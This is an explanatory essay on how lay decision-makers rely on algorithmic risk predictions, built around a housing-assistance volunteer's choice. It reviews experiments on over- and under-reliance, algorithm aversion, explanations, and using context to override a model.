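Suppose only 15% of families with the Marshes' entries and a standing offer of a room from a relative return to the shelter. The volunteer judges this correctly, overrides the predicted 30% and refuses the money. Eight months later, Ms Marsh and her aunt quarrel, and the family returns to the shelter.

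The refusal was right under the 3-to-1 rule, because at a risk of 15% the expected loss is 0.45 points for refusing and 0.85 for paying. But it would count as a failure under relative AI reliance, because the volunteer's first judgement turned out wrong, the answer the prediction supported turned out right, and the volunteer did not switch to it.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this kind of scoring outcome-graded. Fok and Weld object that it can label identical decisions differently. If two loan applicants have the same details and the same prediction, but only one repays, following the prediction counts as appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when the person follows whichever could be expected to do better at the time, the algorithm or their own judgment. By that standard, a patient who chose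 the best doctor in the world chose well, even if the treatment failed.

Outcome grading is especially misleading when the cut-off is far from 50%. About 70 of every 100 families at 30% risk would not return. The recommendation to pay would count as wrong for those 70, even though the programme's rule is to pay for all 100. A volunteer who refused every such family out of suspicion alone would seem to be correcting the model most of the time.

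Strategy grading has its own difficulty, because the grade depends on which information the expectation uses. Based on past performance alone, the model is probably more accurate than an untrained volunteer, so overriding it was inappropriate, but the override becomes appropriate once the aunt's offer is included. Fok and Weld note that a policy based only on past performance can never produce complementarity, because it always defers to the same side. That is a good reason to include the details of the case, but then someone has to know how much weight those details deserve.

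It takes a large group of families to show whether a reason for overriding the model is sound, because a volunteer could blame any single bad outcome on luck. If volunteers refuse 100 families because a relative has offered a room and about 15 come back, the reason was a good one. If about 30 come back, as the model predicted, the offers added no useful information. With only ten families, the expected numbers are 1.5 and 3, which are too close to distinguish.

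### What researchers measure in practice

The accuracy of final decisions is still the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in 2026. Thirteen of the studies report over-reliance and eight report under-reliance. Ten use relative AI reliance, nine use relative self-reliance, and one uses weight of advice.

Measures with the same name are not always comparable. The review's formula for over-reliance divides harmful switches by all initial disagreements, which gives 20% for the person with 100 cases. Some studies divide by the cases in which the prediction was wrong, which gives 50% for the same behaviour. Researchers also disagree about what to count. Suppose a volunteer and a model both wrongly expect a family to return. Ten of the studies use an approach that would treat the volunteer's final answer as over-reliance. Another ten follow Schemmer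 and colleagues, who leave such cases out because the volunteer had reached that answer alone. The remaining two measure whether the AI's influence made the decision better or worse.

Few of the tasks resemble social decisions. The tasks include identifying birds, solving mazes and planning trips. Predicting reoffending appears once, and no task involves allocating housing.

Twenty of the 22 studies used the two-step design, which most of these measures require. Schoeffer and colleagues object that real decision-makers rarely record a judgement before they see the prediction, and that people who do may cling to their first judgement. The Marshes' volunteer, for example, sees the 30% before reading the narrative. Researchers can do without a first judgement by comparing the accuracy of people who are given predictions with that of people who aren't, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance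 to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes. This shows whether predictions help on average, but not which predictions a person was right to follow.

Asking for a first judgement can also change the behaviour under study. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues in which online participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some participants made their own prediction before seeing the model's, while others saw the model's prediction from the start. Those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Two-step experiments may therefore underestimate how often people rely too much or too little on a score they see from the start.

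## What makes lay people follow or reject a prediction

A volunteer who refuses the Marshes despite the 30% prediction might dislike algorithms in general, might have seen this one misjudge another family, or might think the case is too obvious to need help. Researchers have varied conditions like these to see how each affects whether lay people follow a prediction.

### Aversion and appreciation

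In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. Their participants made forecasts, such as how well business students had done on their course, and chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. Some first watched the model get practice cases right and wrong. These participants chose the model less often than people who hadn't watched it, even when they had seen it do better than they did.

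In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described algorithm appreciation, which is giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Participants estimated a number, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and could revise their estimate after receiving advice. Everyone got the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Those who were told it came from an algorithm moved their estimates closer to the advice.

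Both findings can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Dietvorst's participants saw errors and then had to rely entirely on either a model or their own judgment. Logg's participants compared advice from an algorithm with advice from other people, could adjust their estimates partway toward the advice, and had seen no errors. When Logg and colleagues asked people to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened.

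The two tendencies can also appear in the same experiment. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked people to count the heads in photographs of crowds and gave them advice labelled as an algorithm's or as the average guess of 5,000 people. In one version, half of the advice was twice the true number. People gave the algorithm more weight overall, but bad advice reduced its weight by more than 14 points, compared with 11 for the crowd. Counting heads is very different from judging a family, but the Marshes' volunteer could easily do both, taking the 30% more seriously than a neighbour's guess and then dropping the model after one bad surprise.

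### Forty defendants or forty borrowers

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) sets three standards for people who use a risk score. They should predict better with the score than without it. They should know how accurate the score and their own predictions are, and rely on the score accordingly. They should also respond to the score in the same way regardless of the race or gender of the person they are judging.

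To test these standards, Green and Chen recruited workers on Mechanical Turk. One group of 1,156 predicted whether defendants released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date, and another of 732 predicted whether borrowers would default. Each participant read short profiles of 40 people, which put the fields of a table into sentences, and estimated each person's risk from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. A bonus of up to $2 rewarded accurate estimates. Participants worked under one of six conditions:

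- **Baseline:** the profile alone.
- **Prediction:** the profile with the tool's estimate.
- **Default:** the same, with the tool's estimate already filled in as the answer.
- **Judge first:** an answer from the profile alone, then the tool's estimate and a chance to revise.
- **Explanation:** the tool's estimate with a list of the facts that had raised or lowered it.
- **Feedback:** the tool's estimate, then the true outcome after each answer.

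The table shows average scores, calculated as one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. The last row follows from how common the outcomes were.

| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Judge first (final answers) | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Feedback | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| "30%" for everyone | 0.781 | 0.806 |

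The tool improved people's predictions, except among those who judged defendants and received feedback, who did no better than people without the tool. But predictions made without the tool were poor. People judging defendants on their own scored 0.750, the same score anyone would get by answering "50%" every time. With the tool's estimate, they still did slightly worse than someone who answered "30%" all forty times.

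Participants did not meet the second standard. At the end, Green and Chen asked them how confident they were and how accurate they thought the tool was. Each person had seen a different set of 40 cases, so the tool had been more accurate for some than for others. More confident participants were not more accurate in any condition, and in two of the loan conditions they were less accurate. In none of the ten groups that saw the tool did people rate it higher when it had performed better, and in three they rated it lower. Green and Chen also checked whether people relied on the tool more in cases where its estimate was closer to the outcome. They did in one group, which made loan predictions and saw explanations. People in three groups did the opposite, and the other six groups showed no relationship.

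This was a very hard test, though. Participants outside the feedback condition never learned the outcomes, so they had little basis for rating either the tool or themselves. They also saw the same facts as the tool about borrowers, and only race and gender in addition about defendants, so they couldn't be expected to know which of a well-calibrated tool's estimates would be wrong. The feedback group is stronger evidence against lay judgement, because those participants saw every outcome and still rated the tool no more accurately than the others did.

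On the third standard, Green and Chen compared participants' estimates with the baseline group's average for the same defendant. When the tool's estimate was higher than that average, people who saw the plain prediction moved about 50% of the way up to it for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants. In every condition, people's estimates were on average above the tool's for Black defendants and below it for white defendants. That gap was 2.3 percentage points with the plain prediction and 0.6 when people made their own estimate first. A well-calibrated tool can therefore still have unequal effects if its users accept higher risk estimates more readily for some people than for others.

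### Judging before or after seeing the score

In both of Green and Chen's tasks, participants scored best when they made their own prediction before seeing the tool's estimate. Part of the gain was already present in their first answers, which averaged 0.772 for defendants, against 0.750 in the baseline group, although both groups had seen only the profile of the case. Those who judged first seem to have learned from the estimates in earlier cases what a typical risk looks like. This complicates the two-step measures of reliance, because after a few cases a participant's "own" judgement is already partly shaped by the model's estimates.

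Psychologists would expect people to be less influenced by a tool's score if they judge the case first, because people who see a number before making an estimate stay too close to it, an effect called anchoring. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) tested this in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, using 531 online participants and records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania. Participants practised on 14 cases with feedback, then predicted rearrest within three years for 25 more with a tool's help. About half saw the tool's probability alongside the case description. The others made their own prediction before seeing the probability and could then revise it.

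People who judged before seeing the tool's score ended up closer to it than people who saw it at once, the opposite of anchoring. Their final estimates differed from the tool's by 13.3 points on average, compared with 16.1. They also reported revising their estimates because of the tool much more often, in 59% of cases against 36%. Perhaps committing to a number makes the gap harder to ignore. Both groups were about 57% accurate, slightly below the 58% they would have achieved by answering "no" for everyone. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of this experiment is consistent with these results, since judging first brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal but did not help people choose when to rely on the tool. The order of judgement and score therefore affects reliance, but the evidence that it improves decisions comes mostly from Green and Chen. Fogliato and colleagues also looked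 for the racial difference in how people used the tool and did not find it.

The study's most useful finding may be that people moved their probability estimates towards the tool's but rarely changed their yes-or-no answers. Participants gave both. Those who had judged before seeing the tool's estimate moved 37% of the way towards it on average, but changed only about one in ten of their yes-or-no answers. Agreement with the tool's implied answer rose from 61.7% to 65.4%. Someone who recorded only the yes-or-no answers would conclude that people had mostly ignored the tool.

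Much of the remaining disagreement with the tool came from how high a risk people required before predicting rearrest. The tool's estimates were above 50% for about 30% of offenders, while participants predicted rearrest for 59%. Participants still predicted rearrest in a quarter of the cases where they put the risk below 50%. A person can accept the tool's estimate of a 40% risk and consider that high enough to predict rearrest, so disagreeing with the tool doesn't necessarily mean rejecting its estimate.

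Two features of this study limit what it can show about volunteers. Half of the assessments took ten seconds or less, even after attention checks removed about 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the survey. Participants also made predictions rather than sentencing decisions. In the same records, judges imprisoned 68% of people convicted of drug felonies and 21% of those convicted of drug misdemeanours, although the two groups' rearrest rates were almost the same. Judges had reasons to depart from a risk score, and participants never had to consider those reasons.

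### Lay people beside professionals

Catalonia's prison service uses a tool called RisCanvi to assess the risk that a prisoner will commit violence after release. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) gave a machine-learning version of it to 541 online participants and to 68 people with relevant training. The second group consisted of 39 professionals recruited through the Catalan justice department, four criminology students, and 25 students and practitioners of data science. Everyone practised on three cases and then judged eleven, each described by the 23 risk factors the tool uses. Everyone except the control groups then saw the tool's prediction and could revise their own.

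In the main comparison, the group made up mostly of justice professionals revised 37% of their predictions after seeing the tool, online participants about 26%, and data scientists 13%. The trained participants were better at ranking cases by risk. Their average AUC was 0.64 before seeing the tool and 0.71 afterwards, while online participants in the first round started at about 0.59. However, few of the differences between people with the tool and people without it were statistically significant. The professionals may have revised more because some of them already worked with RisCanvi, but there were too few of them to tell.

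The choice of cases also mattered a great deal. In the first online round, the tool's AUC was 0.61 on the selected cases, compared with 0.76 on the full records. After Portela and colleagues replaced two cases, the AUC rose to 0.75. With so few cases, the selection can make the same tool look nearly useless or quite good, which also changes whether a participant's reliance on it looks sensible.

Most groups that had used the tool wanted less automation afterwards than before, even though the tool had generally improved their predictions. This shows that reliance and trust can move in opposite directions.

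### Difficulty, seen errors and stated accuracy

People rely more on advice when a task is difficult. Bogert and colleagues asked participants to estimate the number of people in photographs. In their first experiment, the weight of advice rose by about 0.15 when the photographs showed more people, and by roughly another 0.04 if the advice came from an algorithm. They found the same small extra effect in two further experiments, though they note that earlier studies had found no such effect or the opposite one. Relying more on an algorithm for hard cases is sensible if the algorithm handles them better than people do, as it may when counting a crowd of several hundred.

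In social predictions, a case that is hard for people is often hard for the model as well. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, used this fact to build a set of hard cases. They trained two models, each 66% accurate overall, and picked defendants for whom the two made opposite predictions, so one model had to be wrong. Participants judged 45% of these defendants correctly, compared with 73% of the easy ones. When a volunteer consults a score because a family is hard to assess, the score may also be at its least reliable.

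In the same experiment, people who received feedback on the outcomes of cases later agreed with the tool less. All 493 participants judged 15 defendants, some participants with feedback and some without, and then judged 15 more without feedback. In one group, agreement in the second part was 66% among those who had received feedback and 76% among those who had not. A tool that is right two thirds of the time is wrong in about five of 15 cases, and seeing those errors was apparently enough to lower agreement, although the participants were no more accurate themselves.

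Besides causing aversion, feedback may drive people away from predictions by leading them to expect certainty. Green and Chen's feedback group gave exactly the tool's estimate for 43% of their first defendants, but for only about 26% of later ones. After seeing the first outcome, many people began answering 0% or 100%. They seem to have concluded that because an outcome either happens or doesn't, a good estimate should be equally definite, which would make any estimate of 30% look wrong. A charity that tells its volunteers which families came back should probably group the families by predicted risk, so that volunteers can see that three in ten of those with a 30% risk return.

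There is less evidence on how an algorithm's stated accuracy affects whether people follow it. Green and Chen cite earlier experiments in which people relied on algorithms described as inaccurate and trusted random output when it was described favorably.

### Agreement and pay

People often trust advisers who resemble them, a tendency called homophily. Although an algorithm can't share a person's background, it can reach the same conclusions. Lu and Yin found in 2021 that people treat a model's agreement with them as a sign that it is reliable, especially on cases where they feel sure. Fogliato and colleagues tested whether this also happens on cases where people feel unsure. While participants assessed the first 15 defendants, the researchers switched between two models so that the one on screen agreed with the participant on nine, five or one of the ten hard cases. The models were equally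 accurate, so agreement was not evidence of a better model.

How often the model agreed with people had little effect on how much they relied on it. Without feedback, people whose model had agreed with them on five hard cases later switched to its answers somewhat more often than people whose model had agreed on one, but nine agreements did not raise reliance further. More frequent agreement did, however, make participants who received no feedback surer of their own predictions. If this holds outside the laboratory, a volunteer who keeps finding that the model agrees may stop looking for reasons to doubt the model or their own judgment.

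The researchers also varied the pay. One group earned 36 cents for each correct prediction of rearrest and 18 cents for each correct prediction of no rearrest. A second group had the reverse, and a third earned 27 cents for either. Predicting rearrest therefore paid better at any risk above one third in the first group, but only above two thirds in the second. Yet all three groups predicted rearrest for 57% to 59% of defendants before seeing the model's prediction, even though 90% of participants could state the rewards correctly.

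This is a problem for a rule like the rent programme's 25% cut-off. A volunteer might understand the rule, accept the 30%, and still decide as though the rule did not exist. The sums were small, and nobody's home depended on them. Most research on reliance cannot show what larger rewards would do. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers. Of the 88 that described how payment was structured, 41 mentioned only a base payment and no bonus for good decisions.

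### Asking for a prediction

In nearly all of these experiments, participants are shown the prediction automatically, but outside them people can often choose whether to look. von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) gave people that choice in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*. Each of 2,040 participants read a stranger's statement about weekend plans and decided whether to accuse the writer of lying. An accusation put the writer's bonus at risk. Participants knew that half of the statements were lies and earned 50p for a correct judgement. Without the algorithm, they were right 46% of the time, while the algorithm was right 67% of the time.

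One group received the algorithm's answer automatically. People in two other groups could buy it for 5p, and about 32% did. Following the algorithm was worth about 8p to someone who would otherwise guess, so buying the answer was reasonable for them. But participants had been told only that the algorithm did better than people on average, without a figure.

People who asked for the answer and got it followed it 88% of the time, compared with 57% among those who received it automatically. Most of the difference came from accusations:

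| Share who followed the algorithm | Asked for it | Received it automatically |
|---|---|---|
| When it predicted a true statement | 94% | 87% |
| When it predicted a lie | 85% | 40% |

The algorithm's accuracy explains little of the gap between 87% and 40%. Its error rates imply that about 73% of its "true" answers and 63% of its "lie" answers were correct, so people had a financial reason to follow both. But people were reluctant to accuse anyone of lying, and accused only 19% of writers when they had no algorithm. A volunteer who has to refuse a family may feel a similar reluctance, and find a low risk score harder to act on than a high one.

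von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people who would not have asked ignore a prediction that they receive anyway. The numbers are consistent with this. Suppose that 31% of the automatic group behaved like the people who asked, and the rest accused 20% of writers whatever the algorithm's answer. Accusation rates would be about 40% after a "lie" answer and 15% after a "true" one. The actual rates were 40% and 13%. But the same averages could arise if everyone gave the prediction a little weight, and if asking and paying for advice makes people feel committed to using it.

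When the researchers asked about beliefs afterwards, people who thought the algorithm was better than the average person, or better than themselves, were more likely to have requested its answer. A high opinion of its accuracy did not predict who had requested it, and many people who rated the algorithm highly rated themselves even higher.

### Explanations and panels of advisers

Language models can now write a fluent paragraph supporting any prediction. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations helped 320 online participants predict if a student would pass a course or if a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three groups also saw the model's explanation, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive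 style.

People followed the predictions more often when they came with neutral explanations than when they came with none, and there was weaker evidence that mildly persuasive explanations had the same effect. Accuracy did not improve in any group. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that people with no explanation followed correct predictions noticeably more often than incorrect ones. Explanations narrowed that difference because they made people rely more on wrong predictions, by at least as much as on right ones. A paragraph about why the Marshes are at risk would presumably sound just as plausible if they were not at risk. Green and Chen's much plainer explanations, which only listed the influential facts, did not improve accuracy either.

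Another idea is to show people several predictions. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 crowd workers in Japan one, three or five AI advisers for one of three tasks: predicting a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Each adviser was right 70% of the time and gave a short written reason. People made more accurate decisions with three advisers than with one for income and dating, but not reliably for reoffending. Five advisers did not improve accuracy further.

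Whether the advisers agreed mattered more. The table shows how often people with three advisers switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it.

| Task and panel | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income, unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income, split | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending, unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending, split | 31% | 25% |
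| Dating, unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating, split | 37% | 35% |

Unanimity increased switching by a similar amount whether the panel was right or wrong. One participant said, "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Following the majority is reasonable, since unanimous panels were more accurate than divided ones. But Tsuchiya and Baba drew all the advisers for a task from a single model trained on the same 500 cases, so the advisers could easily make the same mistake. Three similar risk scores for the Marshes from such advisers would be much weaker evidence than three independent assessments.

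### Which cues separate right predictions from wrong ones

A cue can help people decide when to override a prediction only if it varies between cases and is more common when the prediction is wrong. The algorithm label, the stated accuracy, any bonus, whether people make their own judgement before seeing the score, and whether they choose to ask for it are usually the same for every case a person judges. Changing these can correct someone who relies on a model far too much or too little overall, but it can't help them tell which family's prediction is wrong.

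Other cues vary from case to case but are still poor guides to whether a prediction is accurate. A defendant's race changed how people responded to Green and Chen's tool without making their responses more accurate. People resist unwelcome conclusions, such as accusations, largely regardless of how likely they are to be true. They rely more on predictions when the task is difficult, which is often when social predictions are least reliable. Fluent explanations also encourage reliance, though they accompany bad predictions as well as good ones.

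A few cues do indicate whether a prediction is accurate. People can sometimes tell when advice is far off, and Bogert's participants gave less weight to head counts that were double the true number. Agreement among advisers is informative to the extent that the advisers are independent. Agreement between the person and the model is also informative, as it was for the crowd and COMPAS in Broward County, but it can't help when the two disagree and the person has to choose between them.

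The social tasks in these experiments also left out the most promising kind of cue, a fact about the person that the model lacks, such as the aunt's offer to the Marshes. Participants had no such facts apart from race and gender in Green and Chen's defendant profiles, and in one study they had fewer facts than the model.

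## When context should change a prediction

The best-known example of a fact that should override a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. Suppose a formula based on a man's age, job and habits gives him a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula, because broken legs are so rare that nobody would have thought to include them in it.

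Meehl also believed that people see such exceptions too often. In 1989 he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust granted that a clinician who spots a rare fact can beat a statistical method. But they warned that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" (quoted in CogSci Summaries). Clinicians did better overall when they relied only on the statistical prediction.

A volunteer has good reason to override a prediction because of context if four things are true:

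1. The volunteer knows a fact that the model lacks.
2. The fact makes the outcome more or less likely.
3. The prediction does not already reflect the fact through something else in the data.
4. The volunteer gives the fact roughly the right weight.

All four premises are obvious for a broken leg but much less so for the aunt's offer to the Marshes, because such offers are fairly common, often fall through, and may correlate with other entries in the table. Suppose each premise holds in 80% of the cases where someone feels sure of an exception, independently of the others. All four would then hold in only 41% of those cases, so people could be right about each premise most of the time and still see too many exceptions.

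### Updating the 30%

Bayes' rule determines how much a new fact should change a prediction. Suppose that, among families with entries like the Marshes', 10% of those who return to the shelter had been offered a room by a relative, compared with 40% of those who don't return. Of every 100 such families, 30 return, and three of them had an offer. The other 70 don't return, and 28 of them had an offer. So three of the 31 families with an offer return, and learning of an offer should lower the prediction from 30% to about 10%.

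The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after the fact = odds before × (share of returning families with the fact ÷ share of other families with it)

For the Marshes, the updated odds are 3/7 × 10/40, or 3 to 28. The risk falls from 30% to about 10%, well below the programme's 25% cut-off, so the volunteer should refuse the money.

Of the 69 families without an offer, 27 return, or 39%. The model's 30% is an average over families with and without offers, so a volunteer who lowers the estimate when a relative has offered a room should raise it when no relative has. A volunteer who only lowers estimates would give these 100 families an average risk of 24%, though 30 of them will return.

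Volunteers have to guess figures like 10% and 40%. For the Marshes a rough guess is enough, because their risk drops below the cut-off as long as offers are at least 1.3 times as common among families who don't return as among those who do. If a family's risk starts at 60%, an offer would reduce it only to 27% even if that ratio were four, and the programme should still pay. A fact like this is most likely to change the decision when the prediction is close to the cut-off.

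### Counting the offer twice

Now suppose the agency had added a field for family support, and the model had used it to reach the Marshes' 30%. Without the aunt's offer, their other entries would have put them at about 63%. A volunteer who doesn't know about the field might read about the offer, count it a second time and lower the 30% to 10%, as before. The volunteer would then refuse the family, expecting 10 in every 100 such families to come back, when 30 would.

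A model can partly account for a detail even if it has no field for it. Ms Marsh's shorter hours at the bakery appear only in the narrative, but they have probably lowered her monthly income, which is in the table. Families with helpful relatives may also call the homeless hotline less often. Suppose the 10% and 40% describe shelter families in general, but the figures are 30% and 35% among families with the same entries as the Marshes. The offer then lowers the risk only to 27%, because the other entries already reflected most of the information it adds. The right comparison is always between families with the same entries.

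Researchers use the term "unobservable" for a fact that affects the outcome but isn't among the model's inputs, even when a person can see it. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2023), Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish unobservables that add something to a prediction from those that the model's inputs mostly account for. They point out that if nobody has recorded a fact, there is no data to show which kind it is.

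### Telling people what the model can't see

People often don't know what information a model has access to. Holstein and colleagues cite interviews in which professional child-welfare call screeners were unsure which information their model used. To find out whether telling people would help, the researchers ran an experiment with 664 people in the US, most of whom didn't have much experience browsing houses for sale.

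Participants predicted the sale prices of 24 houses. They learned the true price after each of the first 12 and got no feedback on the rest. For each house, they saw eight facts and a model's prediction. The researchers had withheld three of the facts from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. This reduced the model's accuracy from about 81% to 70%. One group received no reminder of the missing facts. Another group learned at the start which three the model lacked, and a third group also saw them highlighted for every house.

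The reminders did not make predictions significantly more accurate. People in all three groups predicted more accurately than the model, by an average of about $17,800 per house. Among the 492 participants with less experience, the single reminder slightly increased errors. Holstein and colleagues suspect that the reminder made them distrust the model without showing them how to correct its predictions.

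Without repeated reminders, some of the 172 more experienced participants dismissed the model altogether. The reminders made participants' answers follow a combination of the model's prediction and the missing facts much more closely. One participant "assumed the model is taking an average stance" on the facts it lacked, then adjusted up or down. This is also the right way to treat the Marshes' 30%, which is an average over families with and without offers.

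The experiment could also show whether people double-counted information. Heating type predicts price well by itself but added only 0.8 points to the model's accuracy, because other facts provide most of the same information. Participants did not overuse it, and only 4% mentioned it when describing their method. But ten of the 12 practice houses had the same heating type, so participants had little reason to notice it.

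Feedback probably explains why the reminders made so little difference. After seeing the true prices of 12 houses, even people without reminders had learned to adjust for bathrooms and materials. The Marshes' volunteer gets no such practice, so a list of what the model lacks might help more, or it might do the same harm as the single reminder.

### Treating the model as a second opinion

People can double-count an entire prediction as well as a single fact. For example, the volunteer might read the Marshes' table and decide that they are at risk because of their low income and two hotline calls. The volunteer might then take the model's 30% prediction as independent confirmation, even though the model used the same income and calls. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

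Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out what it costs. In their model, the person and the AI each form an estimate by averaging clues from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Each source has a precision, which is higher when its estimates are less noisy: τ₀ for background knowledge, τ_H for the person's clues and τ_A for the AI's. T is the sum of the three. A person who weights the sources by their precision but ignores the overlap has an average squared error of

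1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

The first term would be the whole error if the sources were independent. The second is the error added by their overlap. The person causes part of this added error by counting shared clues twice, but the rest is unavoidable because a redundant AI adds less information.

The table shows average squared errors when background knowledge and the person's clues each have a precision of 1, and the AI's clues have a precision of 0.5.

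| Overlap | Person alone | With the AI, ignoring overlap | With the AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Ignoring the overlap does little harm when it is small. At 80%, a person who ignores it would do better never to see the AI's estimate, even though the estimate contains some new information. Amin and colleagues show that any AI helps such a person when the overlap, λ, is below one half, but that above one half the AI helps only if τ_A is greater than (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), so a weak AI makes the person's predictions worse.

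This is a theory, and it makes some generous assumptions, such as that the person knows exactly how precise each source is and makes only one mistake. But Amin and colleagues cite experiments by Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann in which people neglected correlations between sources, and a study by Nikhil Agarwal and others in which radiologists seemed to do the same with AI predictions.

The narrative gives the volunteer more information, but the 30% still depends on the table as much as before. The volunteer should therefore adjust the prediction only for facts in the narrative, not for a separate impression of the table.

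### Testing whether a judgement adds information

A volunteer may feel certain that an offer from a relative matters and be wrong. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) propose a test of such judgements that works even if people don't name the fact they are using. The researcher groups cases that the available models can't distinguish, then checks whether people's judgements still predict the outcome within each group. If they do, the judgements add information that the models don't provide.

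Take 100 families with a predicted risk of 30%, of whom 30 return. A volunteer reads their narratives and sorts them:

| Volunteer's judgement | Families | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Will return | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| Will manage | 40 | 6 (15%) |

The volunteer's judgement improves the prediction, even though the volunteer is right about only 58 families and someone who said "no" every time would be right about 70. Because the two groups differ, replacing the flat 30% with 40% for one group and 15% for the other lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.195.

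Formally, let X be a model's inputs and Y the outcome. A group of cases is indistinguishable to a set of models if, within that group,

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

for every model f in the set, where α is a small tolerance. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, so none of the models does much to separate the cases in the group. If Ŷ is the person's judgement, Alur and colleagues prove that a simple linear formula based on Ŷ has a lower average squared error within the group than any of the models, by at least

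4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α.

For the 100 families, the covariance is 0.06. With α at zero, the guaranteed improvement is 0.0144, just under the actual 0.015.

Alur and colleagues found this pattern in data from an experiment in which people looked at photographs of groups who had tried an escape-room puzzle and predicted which groups had succeeded. A model using 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of participants. Yet within each set of photographs that the model scored alike, participants' predictions were still related to the outcome. This is a little like the Marshes' case, since the model had a list of features and the participants could see the whole photograph.

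The test can't show where the extra information comes from. Alur and colleagues also applied it to 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms that detect a collapsed lung. All eight predicted a collapsed lung for 148 of the patients (29.6%). Three radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients in this group who didn't have one, though they also missed some real cases. The radiologists had seen only the X-rays, so they must have read the same images differently. Volunteers who passed the test might likewise have had no useful context and just interpreted the table better than the model did.

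The test would also be difficult to run on a live housing programme because the method assumes that predictions don't affect outcomes. A family that gets a year's rent because of a high score is less likely to come back. An agency would need outcomes from families whose treatment didn't depend on the score or the volunteer's view.

### What a fact is worth to a decision

A fact can improve a prediction without improving any decision. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure the difference a fact could make to someone who used it perfectly. If D is the information in existing decisions or predictions, and V is the new fact, its value is

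R(D and V) − R(D),

where R is the best average payoff anyone could achieve with that information.

The rent programme's rule gives 3 penalty points for wrongly refusing a family and 1 for wrongly paying. With only the 30% prediction, the best policy for 100 families is to pay all of them, for a total of 70 points. The original figures for offers put the risk of return at 10% for families with an offer and 40% for those without. With these figures, the best policy is to refuse the 31 families with an offer and pay the other 69. Three of the refused families return, which adds 9 points, and 42 of the paid families would have managed without the money, which adds 42. The total is 51, so knowing about offers reduces the penalty by 19 points per 100 families.

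With the weaker figures of 30% and 35%, families with an offer have a risk of 27% and those without have a risk of 32%. Both are above the cut-off, so the programme should pay everyone, and knowing about the offer doesn't improve the decision. It also doesn't help if the model's prediction already fully reflects family support.

Guo and colleagues tested the measure on 421 online participants, who guessed house prices alone and then revised their guesses with a model's help. In this experiment, the model had the extra information. The researchers labeled two of the six facts about each house "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so participants could make little sense of them. One model used all six facts, and another used only the four that participants understood. Both had an average error of about 14%, because the researchers had added noise to the six-fact model. By the new measure, the six-fact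 model could still add more than twice as much to people's own guesses as the other model could.

The better-informed model helped people only slightly more than the other model did. It reduced their error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0, and the margins of error overlapped. The difference was clearer when the screen also highlighted the facts through which the model added to human guesses, with reductions of 6.9 points for the better-informed model and 5.3 for the other. Ordinary explanations, which listed how much each fact had moved the prediction, did no better than no explanation. Showing people new information was evidently not enough for them to use it.

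The measure can also show how much of the available information people fail to use. Guo and colleagues applied it to an earlier study in which 5,524 participants tried to spot deepfakes, which are videos altered with AI. An AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions and then decided for themselves, their decisions contained about 30%, less than half as much as the AI's predictions alone.

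### When the right weight is unknown

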